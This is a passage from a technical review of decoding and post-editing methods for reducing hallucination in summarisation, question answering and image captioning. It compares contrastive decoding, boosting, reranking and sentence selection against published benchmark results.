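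The measure of hallucination is questionable because it uses the same kind of similarity that guided the decoding. It is also lenient when a caption confuses similar sounds. "Horse is trotting" and "Someone is running on wood" have a similarity of 0.72, which Sridhar and colleagues consider an advantage because the two sounds are hard to tell apart. But for a deaf reader, a caption that mentions a person instead of a horse is plainly wrong. No human listeners checked the captions.

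### Choosing what most outputs agree on

A model that samples several summaries of the ferry item may write "three days" in most of them and "three weeks" in one. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses this agreement by scoring each candidate on its average similarity to the model's other outputs and picking the one with the highest score. It needs no detector and works even when a company provides only a model's text, not its probabilities.

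In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) account for epistemic uncertainty by drawing outputs from several models. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on XSum in four separate runs and compared the results with ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding from a single model. The FactCC score rose from 27.5 to 32.9, while ROUGE-L hardly changed (25.7 and 25.5). But FactCC improved only when they compared each summary with others from the same model. When they pooled the summaries from all four models, which is a more thorough comparison, the score was 27.4. Because the gain depends so much on how the summaries are compared, it needs confirmation.

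Agreement alone says nothing about the source, and a model with a strong language prior may make the same mistake every time. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, therefore add a detector. Their method, ConSUM, generates 16 candidates and another 64 summaries to compare them with, then ranks the candidates by:

score = 0.75 × agreement with the 64 summaries + 0.25 × consistency with the article

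The program first puts both parts on a common scale. With Llama-3 on CNN/DailyMail, the score from FIZZ, a detector not used in the selection, rose from 25.0 to 28.5. Ranking by the consistency detector alone gave 31.1 and ranking by agreement alone gave 24.7, so comparing the summaries with one another did not improve the score on this measure. The candidates that FIZZ rated best in each pool averaged 55.7. Some of those ratings would be detector errors, but the gap suggests that the model often writes a better summary than the one the program selects.

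Human readers noticed little difference when they rated the factuality of BART's summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles on a five-point scale. The ordinary summaries scored 4.79 and the best version of ConSUM 4.87, while a version with a different detector scored 4.77. The beam search results in Wan and colleagues' study also suggest that CNN/DailyMail is a poor dataset for showing improvement. ConSUM requires substantial computation, because comparing 16 candidates with 64 other summaries takes 1,024 comparisons per article.

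### Selecting sentences instead of summaries

Every finished summary in a pool may contain an error, in which case reranking cannot produce a faithful one. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, avoid this by taking the summaries apart:

1. The model writes 12 summaries of the same source.
2. A program splits them into sentences and removes exact duplicates.
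3. It scores each sentence for coverage, based on word overlap with the source, and for support, using the MiniCheck detector.
4. It selects a set of sentences within a fixed limit, or budget, and puts them in the order in which the source presents the same information.

In its general form, the selection maximises:

total = Σ u(i) − α Σ R(i, j)

The first sum adds the combined coverage and support scores u of the selected sentences. The second adds the redundancy R of each pair, which is weighted by α and subtracted to limit repetition. Suppose two sentences about the ferry stopping for three days score 0.90 and 0.85 and have a redundancy of 0.9, while a sentence about the 400 passengers scores 0.70 and has a redundancy of 0.1 with the first. With a budget of two sentences and α = 0.5, the two ferry sentences score 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.30. The first sentence and the one about passengers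 score 0.90 + 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.55, so the program selects those.

The largest gains came on Multi-News, where each input is several news articles on the same event. AlignScore and FaithLens are detectors that were not used in the selection.

| Model and dataset | MiniCheck | AlignScore | FaithLens | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Multi-News | 60.5 → 83.2 | 59.0 → 72.6 | 68.5 → 95.1 | 38.8 → 32.2 |
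| PRIMERA, Multi-News | 63.1 → 85.4 | 53.3 → 71.3 | 64.5 → 79.7 | 41.1 → 36.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, CNN/DailyMail | 76.0 → 87.6 | 75.1 → 79.6 | 99.1 → 98.9 | 39.0 → 26.4 |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 95.0 → 97.7 | 91.6 → 94.6 | 98.0 → 99.6 | 44.1 → 39.2 |

MiniCheck was used both to choose the sentences and to score them, so scores from the other two detectors, AlignScore and FaithLens, are better evidence. Those scores also rose sharply on Multi-News, but on CNN/DailyMail the Llama summaries gained 4.5 points on AlignScore and nothing on FaithLens, and their overlap with the references fell by a third. The table shows results for a selector that uses a more elaborate formula to encourage variety, but a simple selector that adds the best remaining sentence at each step did almost as well. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having many scored sentences to choose from.

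With budgets from two to five sentences, BART's selected summaries scored higher than its ordinary ones on all five detectors. They were also longer at every budget, so shorter length doesn't explain the improvement. The method kept to the budget every time, whereas ordinary BART, when asked for five sentences, produced exactly five in only 14% of cases.

In 100 comparisons on CNN/DailyMail, student annotators preferred the selected summary 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times. They rated the selected summary higher for consistency with the source (4.47 against 4.03 out of 5) and slightly lower for coherence (4.36 against 4.42). Only one student judged each pair, so agreement between annotators is unknown. The lower coherence is unsurprising, since the sentences come from different summaries. Combining them may also make the summary less faithful, because "he" in a supported sentence can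 refer to the wrong person when a different sentence comes before it, and a detector that checks one sentence at a time would miss this error.

### Raising the scores of words from the input

All the methods so far generate extra text and then choose between versions. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, instead change the logits directly, adding a boost to every token that appears in the input. The idea comes from watermarking, in which a program slightly favours certain words so that others can later recognise the text as machine-written. There are three variants:

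- Static boosting adds the same amount δ to every token from the input.
- Context-aware boosting sets the amount for each input by comparing the model's first-token probabilities with and without the source text.
- Token-aware boosting also gives larger boosts to tokens that the model attends to at that moment and whose meaning is closer to the source as a whole.

For the second variant, the boost is:

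δ = δ(min) + (δ(max) − δ(min)) × D

D runs from 0, when the source makes no difference to the probabilities, to 1, when the two probability distributions do not overlap. With limits of 1 and 3, a D of 0.5 gives a boost of 2.

Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its odds against an unboosted token by exp(δ). If a model gives "weeks" a probability of 0.5 and "days" 0.4 after "three", a boost of 1 for "days" raises its odds against "weeks" from 0.8 to 2.2. Static boosting does not stop a summary from swapping the ports "Oban" and "Craignure", because both appear in the ferry item. PtGen, the copying model that Maynez and colleagues tested, often made this kind of error.

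Zhang and colleagues compare their variants with context-aware decoding, which subtracts the scores the model gives when run without the input. The table shows results for Mistral-7B. FactKB is a trained detector. NQ-Swap contains questions about passages in which a different name replaces the true answer.

| Method | XSum, FactKB | XSum, ROUGE-L | NQ-Swap, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 39.2 | 16.6 | 50.1% |
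| Static boosting | 54.3 | 14.7 | 36.1% |
| Context-aware boosting | 56.0 | 14.6 | 36.0% |
| Token-aware boosting | 48.7 | 14.8 | 35.7% |

On XSum, boosting raised FactKB by 9 to 17 points over context-aware decoding and lowered ROUGE-L by about 2. Adapting the boost to the input made little difference. The token-aware variant had a lower FactKB score than the simpler ones with all three models tested, and took 9.4 seconds per summary compared with 1.3 for static boosting. The summarisation results do not include ordinary decoding, so we can't tell how much any of these methods improves on it.

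Boosting did much worse when the input contradicted what the model had learned. An adaptive form of context-aware decoding answered 73.8% of the NQ-Swap questions correctly with Mistral-7B and 86.5% with Llama-3-8B, while no boosting variant exceeded 37% with any model. A moderate boost may not overcome a strong memory, whereas the subtraction in context-aware decoding lowers the score of the remembered answer.

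Three annotators rated outputs for 100 examples from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from NQ-Swap. Token-aware boosting scored 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.03 for the adaptive method and 3.82 for ordinary context-aware decoding. These ratings are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not report them separately for each dataset. Boosting may have scored well enough on the news articles to make up for its wrong answers on NQ-Swap.

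### How much of the gain is copying?

Boosting the words of the input encourages a model to copy, but Zhang and colleagues do not measure copying. Their ROUGE scores give indirect evidence, because the references in CNN/DailyMail are closer to the articles' wording than those in XSum. More copying would therefore raise ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail and lower it on XSum. With two of the three models, context-aware boosting did score higher than context-aware decoding on CNN/DailyMail and lower on XSum, but the lower XSum score could also mean that the summaries left out unsupported details that the references contain. With Llama 2, boosting improved ROUGE-L on both datasets.

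Wang, Wang and Xu do not measure copying either, and their selection method rewards it in two ways. A copied sentence shares many words with the source, which raises its coverage score, and it is very likely to pass MiniCheck. The method cannot make the model copy more than it already does in its 12 summaries, but it can favour the sentences with the most copying.

The best evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who measured how far the summaries in their human evaluation departed from the wording of the articles. Compared with beam search, lookahead raised the share of faithful summaries by 30% and lowered originality by 7% by this measure. They infer that copying explains only a small part of the gain. But the two percentages are on different scales, and a small increase in copying could remove many errors if it affects the names and numbers that models most often get wrong. When they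 added a reward for original wording to the lookahead score, the summaries became less like the articles with only a small loss of faithfulness, which is stronger evidence that faithfulness and originality can improve together.

A more direct test would count errors only in sentences that the model phrases in its own words, as Pham and colleagues did for preference training. If the error rate in those sentences stays the same while the overall rate falls, the method has only made the model copy more. That may be acceptable for a summary of a contract or a patient record, where the original wording is often the safest. It is much less useful for plain-language summaries, whose readers need the source reworded.

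## Does subtracting the model's prior expectations reduce hallucination?

Contrastive decoding also changes a model's logits, but it computes the correction from the model's own outputs. At each step, the model runs once with the input and once with the input missing or damaged. The second run shows roughly what the model would predict from its training and the preceding words alone, and the decoder subtracts part of its scores from those of the first run. If language priors cause hallucinations, subtracting them should reduce hallucination.

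Subtracting the model's prior expectations helps when a document contradicts what the model has learned, but it also makes many correct answers wrong. With images, most of the published gains seem to come from other changes to decoding.

### Measuring what the document adds

In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, LLaMA still answered "Two", which was correct until 2022.

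Their method, context-aware decoding, measures how much the document c changes the probability of each possible next token y. With x as the question and the words generated so far, this is the pointwise mutual information:

PMI(y) = log [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]

PMI is positive for a token that the document makes more likely and negative for one that it makes less likely. The method multiplies the ordinary probability by the ratio inside the brackets, raised to a power α that sets the strength of the correction:

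adjusted p(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

In logarithms, this is (1 + α) log p(y | c, x) − α log p(y | x). A token's logit differs from its log probability only by a constant that is the same for all tokens, so the formula also works on logits:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the document − α × logit without it

With α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. Here is the World Cup question with invented logits and α = 0.5:

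| Token | With the document | Without it | Adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 1.75 |
| three | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |

If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "three" would rise from 0.38 to 0.73. The document had already made "three" about 13 times as likely as it was without the document, but "two" was still more likely because its prior probability was so high.

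Another way to see the correction is through the gap for each token:

Δ = logit with the document − logit without it

The method adds αΔ to each token's logit, where Δ is the logit with the document minus the logit without it. Here Δ is +1.5 for "three" and −1.5 for "two", so "three" gains on "two". A correct token gains on a wrong one only if its Δ is larger, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose the document and the model's memory agree on the correct answer, which scores 4.0 with the document and 3.5 without. A wrong word that also appears in the document might score 3.0 with it and 1.0 without. At α = 1, the correct answer gets 4.5 and the wrong word gets 5.0, so the subtraction creates an error.

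For summaries, the second run gets the same request and the summary so far, but not the article. The model therefore predicts how a summary that starts this way usually continues. In *CoCoA* (2025), a later variant, the prompt includes the instruction to summarise "the document" in one sentence even when there is no document.

### Large gains on contradictory passages

Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for questions about passages that conflict with the model's knowledge. The table shows three of their eight models, before and after the change. The first two columns are scores from the FactKB detector and the last two are percentages of correct answers. Natural Questions has the original passages that NQ-Swap alters.

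| Model | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 38.2 → 45.6 | 81.7 → 87.0 | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA 30B | 47.7 → 66.4 | 76.8 → 87.8 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 29.8 → 35.0 | 90.4 → 93.1 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

LLaMA's accuracy on NQ-Swap almost quadrupled. FLAN-T5, which was instruction-tuned, already followed the altered passages most of the time and gained much less. Its accuracy on the unaltered passages fell slightly, though it had trained on that dataset.

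Another test, MemoTrap, asks for a well-known saying with the wrong ending, such as "Better late than" followed by "early". LLaMA 30B gave the requested ending 25.8% of the time with ordinary decoding and 50.6% with the subtraction. Among OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, larger models gained more from the subtraction on both conflict tests. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they have memorised.

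The summaries also show the intended effect. One XSum article was about the death of an Irish actor called Lally. The ordinary summary described him as a Westminster actor, first name Pat, aged 82, but none of these details were in the article. With context-aware decoding, the summary named two of the series he had appeared in, both mentioned in the article.

*Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (Xu, 2023) repeated the summary experiments with eight models and a weaker correction (α = 0.3). The average FactKB score rose from 50.1 to 58.0 on XSum and from 85.2 to 88.4 on CNN/DailyMail. FactKB also rose on two datasets in which the summary has to answer a question, but overlap with the references fell slightly on average. For the largest FLAN-T5 model, single-word ROUGE on debate summaries dropped from 20.6 to 16.2. The method was also slower, taking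 0.077 seconds per token compared with 0.042 for ordinary decoding.

In both studies, the ordinary summaries came from random sampling. Research on the image versions shows why this matters a great deal when interpreting these gains.

### Damaging the image

A vision-language model can describe a picture with its language prior alone, so the same subtraction should expose objects that it expects but does not see. The main versions differ in how they weaken the second run:

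- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) leaves the image alone and puts a misleading instruction before the request.
- Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that the model's early layers attend to least. It is cheaper than VCD because the second run starts partway through the network and processes a much shorter input.

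Other versions include M3ID, which removes the whole image, and the method in *Mask What Matters* (2026), which removes the most salient visual evidence. The formula is the same as for text, except that the damaged input replaces the input without the document. VCD, ICD and SID usually use α = 1.

Subtraction on its own can rank an irrelevant token above a sensible one. Suppose the word "table" has a logit of 3.0 with the photo and 4.5 with the noisy version, while an irrelevant token has −4.0 and −10.0. At α = 1, VCD doubles the first logit and subtracts the second, so "table" gets 1.5 and the irrelevant token gets 2.0. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), the paper that introduced VCD, explains that a model given a distorted image still follows grammar and common sense, so penalising everything it predicts also penalises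 good words.

VCD therefore includes an adaptive plausibility constraint, which ICD and SID also use. The decoder keeps a token only if:

p(token | image) ≥ β × p(most likely token | image)

With the usual β of 0.1, the decoder keeps only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. The irrelevant token above has less than a thousandth of the probability of "table", so the decoder discards it. When the most likely token has a probability above about 0.91, no other token meets the threshold and the subtraction changes nothing. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes this effect, in which the contrast influences the choice of words only when the model is unsure.

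According to *ClearSight* (2025), VCD takes extra time to process the distorted image and makes the text less coherent. Other researchers have since questioned whether VCD reduces hallucination at all.

### A push towards "yes"

Much of the evidence for the image versions came from POPE, where the right answer to half of the questions is "yes". In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) reran the methods on two sets of these questions with LLaVA-1.5, using greedy decoding throughout.

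| Questions and measure | Greedy | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random objects: correct | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| MSCOCO, random objects: answered "yes" | 39.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| GQA, adversarial objects: correct | 80.9% | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| GQA, adversarial objects: answered "yes" | 54.0% | 63.3% | 57.8% |

Both methods made the model answer "yes" more often. This improved accuracy on the MSCOCO questions, where the model had answered "yes" too rarely. Accuracy fell on GQA, another collection of photos, because the model already answered "yes" too often there.

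The cause is the second run, in which the model is given a noisy image. In that run it answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the MSCOCO questions, although the noise is supposed to make it report objects that aren't there. A low rate is understandable if the model can't make out the objects. Subtracting scores that lean towards "no" then makes "yes" more likely, whether or not the object is in the original photo.

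Yin and colleagues got similar gains by pushing the model toward answering "yes", which does not address hallucination. Asking the model to answer "yes" if possible raised accuracy on the MSCOCO questions to 87.6%. Switching the answer to "yes" whenever the choice was close raised it to 89.6%, a larger gain than VCD's.

### The constraint turns sampling into greedy decoding

Many papers on these methods sample their answers, and the plausibility constraint has a large effect of its own when they do. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5 gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about a phone that is not in the picture. Sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", so the model always answers correctly, as it would with greedy decoding.

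On the GQA questions with LLaVA-1.5, the constraint alone raised sampling accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. Full VCD raised it by 1.3 to 2.8 points, and clearly outperformed the constraint alone only when the absent objects were chosen at random.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to free descriptions. They had three models describe 500 MSCOCO photos and calculated CHAIRs, the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object. In this test, VCD and SID both sampled from the adjusted probabilities with the constraint switched on.

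| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

With 500 captions in each cell, a difference of a few points could be chance, but greedy decoding had the lowest hallucination rate with all three models. The second row is the best comparison for VCD and SID because it differs from them only in lacking the subtraction. Adding the subtraction increased hallucination in five of the six cases. The exception was SID on LLaVA-1.5, where the rate fell by 1.6 points.

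Adding the subtraction to greedy decoding, which the table does not cover, also increased hallucination when Yin and colleagues tested it with shorter captions. CHAIRs rose from 21.6 with greedy decoding alone to 25.4 with VCD and 24.9 with SID.

### What the subtraction does inside the model

To find out why the methods fail, Bendre and colleagues examined LLaVA-1.5's internal activations as it answered 9,000 POPE questions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether the object in the question was in the photo. By layer 8 of 32, the probe could rank a present object above an absent one 96% of the time. By layer 12, another probe could predict at least as reliably whether the model was about to hallucinate. So well before the model answers, its activations often contain the information needed to correct the answer.

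The subtraction makes little use of this information. Among 257 questions to which LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes", VCD pushed the score further towards "yes" in 96.5% of cases. The average push was 3.3 on these wrong answers and 3.6 on correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them. This is partly because the damaged image still shows a good deal. A probe on the second run ranked present objects above absent ones 78% of the time with VCD and 94% with ICD, which leaves the image intact. Information about the object that both runs contain largely cancels out when the decoder subtracts one from the other.

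Bendre and colleagues then replaced VCD's separate adjustment for each question with its average over all questions. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding. The average is the same for every photo, so it contains no information about any particular one. On this test, then, tailoring the adjustment to each question made VCD less accurate.

In captions, the subtraction raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than it lowered them, with every method and model tested. With VCD on LLaVA-1.5, for example, it raised the scores of 66.5% of hallucinated objects and 61.1% of real ones. This result exaggerates the problem because it counts only the words the model wrote. If the subtraction had lowered a hallucinated word's score enough, the word would usually not be in the caption.

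An analysis in the appendix avoids much of this bias by including every object among the ten most likely words at each step. Hallucinated objects were adjusted upward more often than downward in only three of its nine combinations of model and method. SID looks better than Bendre and colleagues' conclusion suggests, because its average adjustment was larger for real objects than for hallucinated ones in all three models (0.5 against −0.2, 0.6 against 0.2, and 1.1 against 0.4). A larger adjustment favors real objects even when both adjustments are positive. SID's adjustment therefore seems to carry some information about the image, but too little to beat greedy decoding.

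The last test replaced the adjustments with random numbers of the same average size and spread. On LLaVA-1.5, 51.4% of captions then had a hallucinated object, compared with 57.2% with VCD's real adjustments. For SID, the figures were 51.5% and 51.8%. The noise was small and the constraint was still on, so the results with random numbers should be close to the 53.4% for sampling with the constraint only. The two-point difference is probably chance, not evidence that noise reduces hallucination.

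### A partial defence

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accept much of this criticism but argue that it applies to some methods more than others. Like Yin and colleagues, they separate two kinds of change on yes-or-no questions:

| Decoding | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
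| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |

VCD and SID increased "yes" answers both when the object was present and when it was absent, while ICD reduced them in both cases. Only AvisC, which builds its second run by changing how the model attends to parts of the image, led the model to identify more of the real objects and report fewer absent ones. SID has the highest overall accuracy, so a reader who looked only at the last column would prefer it. A real correction should produce AvisC's pattern, but the plausibility constraint alone would also produce it if the answers were sampled, because the constraint moves sampled answers toward greedy choices, which are more accurate on both kinds of question.

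Chen and colleagues therefore also built a test without the constraint. A model gets a photo and five possible objects, some present and some absent, and the program reads the raw logits from both runs at the same point in the text. The score is:

margin = average Δ of the present objects − average Δ of the absent ones

In the World Cup example, with one right and one wrong answer, the margin would be 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3.0. Across 2,000 photos, some methods consistently favoured the real objects, while others made strong corrections but also introduced more errors. Raising α improved some methods and made others worse, as we would expect if some margins are positive and others negative. Subtracting the model's prior expectations may therefore still work if someone finds the right way to damage the input. But choosing between five objects is much easier than writing a description, and a positive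 margin does not mean that captions improve.

Results on captions are harder to interpret because the subtraction affects every word. Chen and colleagues found that all five methods they tested produced more descriptive words than sampling alone. They then had a model continue captions from either a plain opening or one with extra description but no extra objects. Among continuations of the same length, 20.0% had a hallucinated object after the plain opening and 31.7% after the descriptive one. A method could therefore improve the choice of each object and still increase hallucination by making the text more descriptive.

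### How far the criticism reaches text

Context-aware decoding does not depend on yes-or-no questions, and the version by Shi and colleagues has no plausibility constraint. They compared it with greedy decoding on NQ-Swap, where passages contradict the model's knowledge, so its large gains there do not come from replacing sampling.

The gains on summaries are harder to interpret because the baseline was nucleus sampling. Wan and colleagues' crowd workers judged far fewer XSum summaries faithful with nucleus sampling than with greedy decoding, so a method can improve a lot on sampling just by making likely words likelier. Context-aware decoding can do this without a constraint. When the model gives two words equal probability without the article, the formula multiplies the difference between their logits by 1 + α. With α = 0.5, a word that had a probability of 0.8 against a single rival then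 has 0.89. Some of the gain on summaries may therefore be unrelated to the language prior. Xu's replication also used sampling, so it doesn't settle the question.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, used greedy decoding throughout after finding that it beat nucleus sampling on CNN/DailyMail. On dialogue summaries, their variant of context-aware decoding scored 4.16 points higher than greedy decoding on the AlignScore detector and 2.19 points higher than standard context-aware decoding. Standard context-aware decoding therefore scored about two points higher than greedy decoding, so the benefit for summaries seems real but small.

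Their question-answering results confirm the gains on contradictory passages and show how much the method lowers accuracy elsewhere. The figures are percentages of correct answers, first with greedy decoding and then with context-aware decoding at α = 1.

| Model | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 54.9 → 80.4 | 44.3 → 37.9 | 85.5 → 71.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.8 → 77.9 | 44.6 → 36.0 | 85.7 → 40.2 |
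| Llama 3 70B | 55.7 → 81.3 | 44.1 → 34.1 | 90.2 → 54.6 |

Subtracting the model's prior expectations is much better than Context-Fidelity Boosting at overriding what the model has memorized. But on TriviaQA, where the passages are ordinary, subtraction lost between 14 and 46 percentage points.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, found that accuracy fell even on questions that should suit the method, where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong. With Llama 3 8B, exact matches with the right answer fell from 59.5% to 21.8%. In their examples, Llama 3 often gave the right answer and then kept copying from the document. Qwen2.5 stopped too early, writing "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark". Mistral sometimes wrote rows of underscores or website boilerplate.

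These failures follow from the formula, which also adjusts the token that ends the answer. If the document makes the model slightly more likely to continue, the subtraction amplifies that tendency. The plausibility constraint was designed to block nonsense like the boilerplate. Exact matching makes the results look worse than they are, because it marks a right answer as wrong if more text from the document follows it, even though the output is still faithful. All four models in this comparison were also base models, which have no instruction tuning and are more likely to keep generating text after the answer.

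Newer instruction-tuned models show smaller effects in both directions. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. When outputs were sampled both with and without the correction, the models gained an average of 7.8 points on passages that contradict their knowledge and lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. With greedy decoding in both conditions, a weaker correction and a partly different set of models, the gain was 4.9 points and the loss 3.4.

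One ordinary passage said that a basketball team's longest winning streak was 111 games. Without context-aware decoding, the model answered "111", but with it the model answered "two", the number of long streaks the passage mentioned. The method turned 12.2% of correct answers on ordinary passages into errors, while sampling a second answer did so for 2.7%. Although the method is meant to tie the model to its input, it changed 18.5% of the original answers that appeared word for word in an ordinary passage, and 41% of those changes produced an answer that was not in the passage.

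### Subtracting only when it is needed

Most newer variants try to keep the gain on contradictory inputs without the losses elsewhere. AdaCAD sets α separately for each token, using a measure of how much the two runs' probabilities differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). For summaries, it keeps the value at 0.3 or above because the two runs hardly differ on the opening words, which tend to be generic. With Llama 3 8B, AdaCAD answered 62.3% of NQ-Swap questions and 82.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, keeping about half the gain on NQ-Swap and avoiding nearly all the loss on TriviaQA.

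Jiang and colleagues go further by reversing the correction when the model is more confident without the document than with it, which moves the answer back towards the model's memory. When the document was wrong and the memory right, this raised the share of true answers from 1–5% to 16–33%. Under the strict definition, those answers are hallucinations because they contradict the input. When the document was right and the memory wrong, the method made three of the four models slightly worse, by two to four percentage points. It is suitable for answering questions from unreliable web pages, but not for summarising a contract.

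Lee and colleagues instead decide whether an answer needs correcting before they correct it. Their analysis splits the effect of any decoding method into two parts:

average change = share of supported answers × change on those + share of unsupported answers × change on those

Nearly all the damage from context-aware decoding comes from changing answers that the passage already supported, which here means that the answer appears in the passage word for word. On ordinary passages, the method lost 3.4 points on supported answers and gained 1.3 on unsupported ones, which gives the overall loss of 2.1. On contradictory passages, it lost only 0.2 and gained 8.0.

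Their method, Accept-or-Repair, therefore works in steps:

1. The model answers normally, and the program keeps the answer if it appears in the passage.
2. Otherwise, the model answers again without the passage, to show what it remembers.
3. The program tries context-aware decoding, and then a version in which the second run receives an instruction to ignore the passage. It returns the first new answer that appears in the passage.
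4. It rejects a new answer that repeats the remembered one when the passage favours something else.

This improved results by 12.5 points on contradictory passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones. It made only four of 24,639 correct answers on the ordinary passages wrong. Replacing the subtraction with further ordinary samples lowered the average score by 3.9 points, so the subtraction itself contributed. But the method suits these questions because the right answer is usually a short phrase copied from the passage. A summary that says "mend" where the article says "repair" would fail the check, so summaries would need a detector that recognises paraphrase.

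### What a fair comparison needs

The problems with earlier results suggest several controls for any new contrastive method:

- Both sides should use the same way of choosing words. If the baseline is greedy, the contrastive method should also take the highest adjusted score. If both sample, the baseline needs the same plausibility constraint.
- Researchers should replace the contrast with something that cannot contain information about the input, such as a constant for yes-or-no questions or random numbers for captions. If the result is just as good, the contrast is not responsible for it.
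- Results should show how many correct answers the method spoils as well as how many errors it fixes. For objects, this means reporting errors on present and absent ones separately.
- Tests need ordinary inputs as well as contradictory ones, in roughly the proportions that users will meet. A five-point gain on contradictory passages and a three-point loss on ordinary ones is a net loss if fewer than three in eight passages contradict the model.
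- The baseline should be allowed the same amount of computation. Xu's figures show that two runs can take nearly twice as long as one, and the same time could pay for a second summary and a detector to choose between them.

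## Can a finished summary or caption be corrected?

Post-editing usually requires only the input and the finished text, whereas contrastive decoding requires a model's logits and further training requires its weights. Post-editing therefore also works on the output of commercial models whose logits and weights are hidden. An editor has to detect that a text contains an error, locate the wrong words, and replace, rewrite or delete them.

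Published post-editing systems help most when the draft is poor and they have better evidence than the model that wrote it. A good draft has fewer errors to fix and more correct text that an edit could damage.

### What an imperfect detector can achieve

Suppose a set of summaries makes 100 claims, of which 10 are unsupported. A detector catches 70% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 7 bad claims and 4.5 good ones. Deleting everything it flags leaves 88.5 claims, of which 3 are unsupported, or 3.4%. In general:

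remaining error rate = u(1 − c) / [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)(1 − w)]

Here u is the share of claims that are unsupported, c is the share of unsupported claims that the detector catches, and w is the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags.

The error rate falls by two-thirds, but the editor also deletes 4.5 good claims. With a better summariser, the editor deletes many more good claims for each error it removes. If only 2 of the 100 claims are unsupported, the same detector catches 1.4 of them and flags 4.9 good ones, so the editor deletes 3.5 good claims for every bad one.

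Rewriting the flagged claims instead of deleting them keeps all 100, but the editor can also make mistakes. Suppose it repairs 80% of the unsupported claims it receives and introduces errors into 20% of the supported ones. The text then has 3 errors that the detector missed, 1.4 failed repairs and 0.9 new errors, so 5.3% of its claims are unsupported, a higher share than after deletion.

### One faulty sentence, repaired in different ways

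In *Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing*, Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues (2022) ran several editors on a sentence about share prices at the end of 2015. The article gives the oil price as $37.60 a barrel, but the summary puts it at $28. The table shows how each version of the sentence ends.

| Method | End of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Original summary | "oil prices languished at $28 a barrel for much of the year" |
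| Replacing names and numbers | No change |
| Rewriting | "languished at $37.60 per barrel but remain down 35% over the year" |
| Deleting by rule | "oil prices languished at a for much of the year" |
| Compressing | "oil prices languished for much of the year" |

The replacement method identified no suitable substitute, although the article contains another price. Rewriting gave the most informative result. Rule-based deletion removed the error but broke the grammar. Compression, the method that Fabbri and colleagues propose, also deletes the error but repairs the sentence around it. In this case, it also removed the date of the trading day, which came earlier in the sentence.

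### Replacing entities with words from the document

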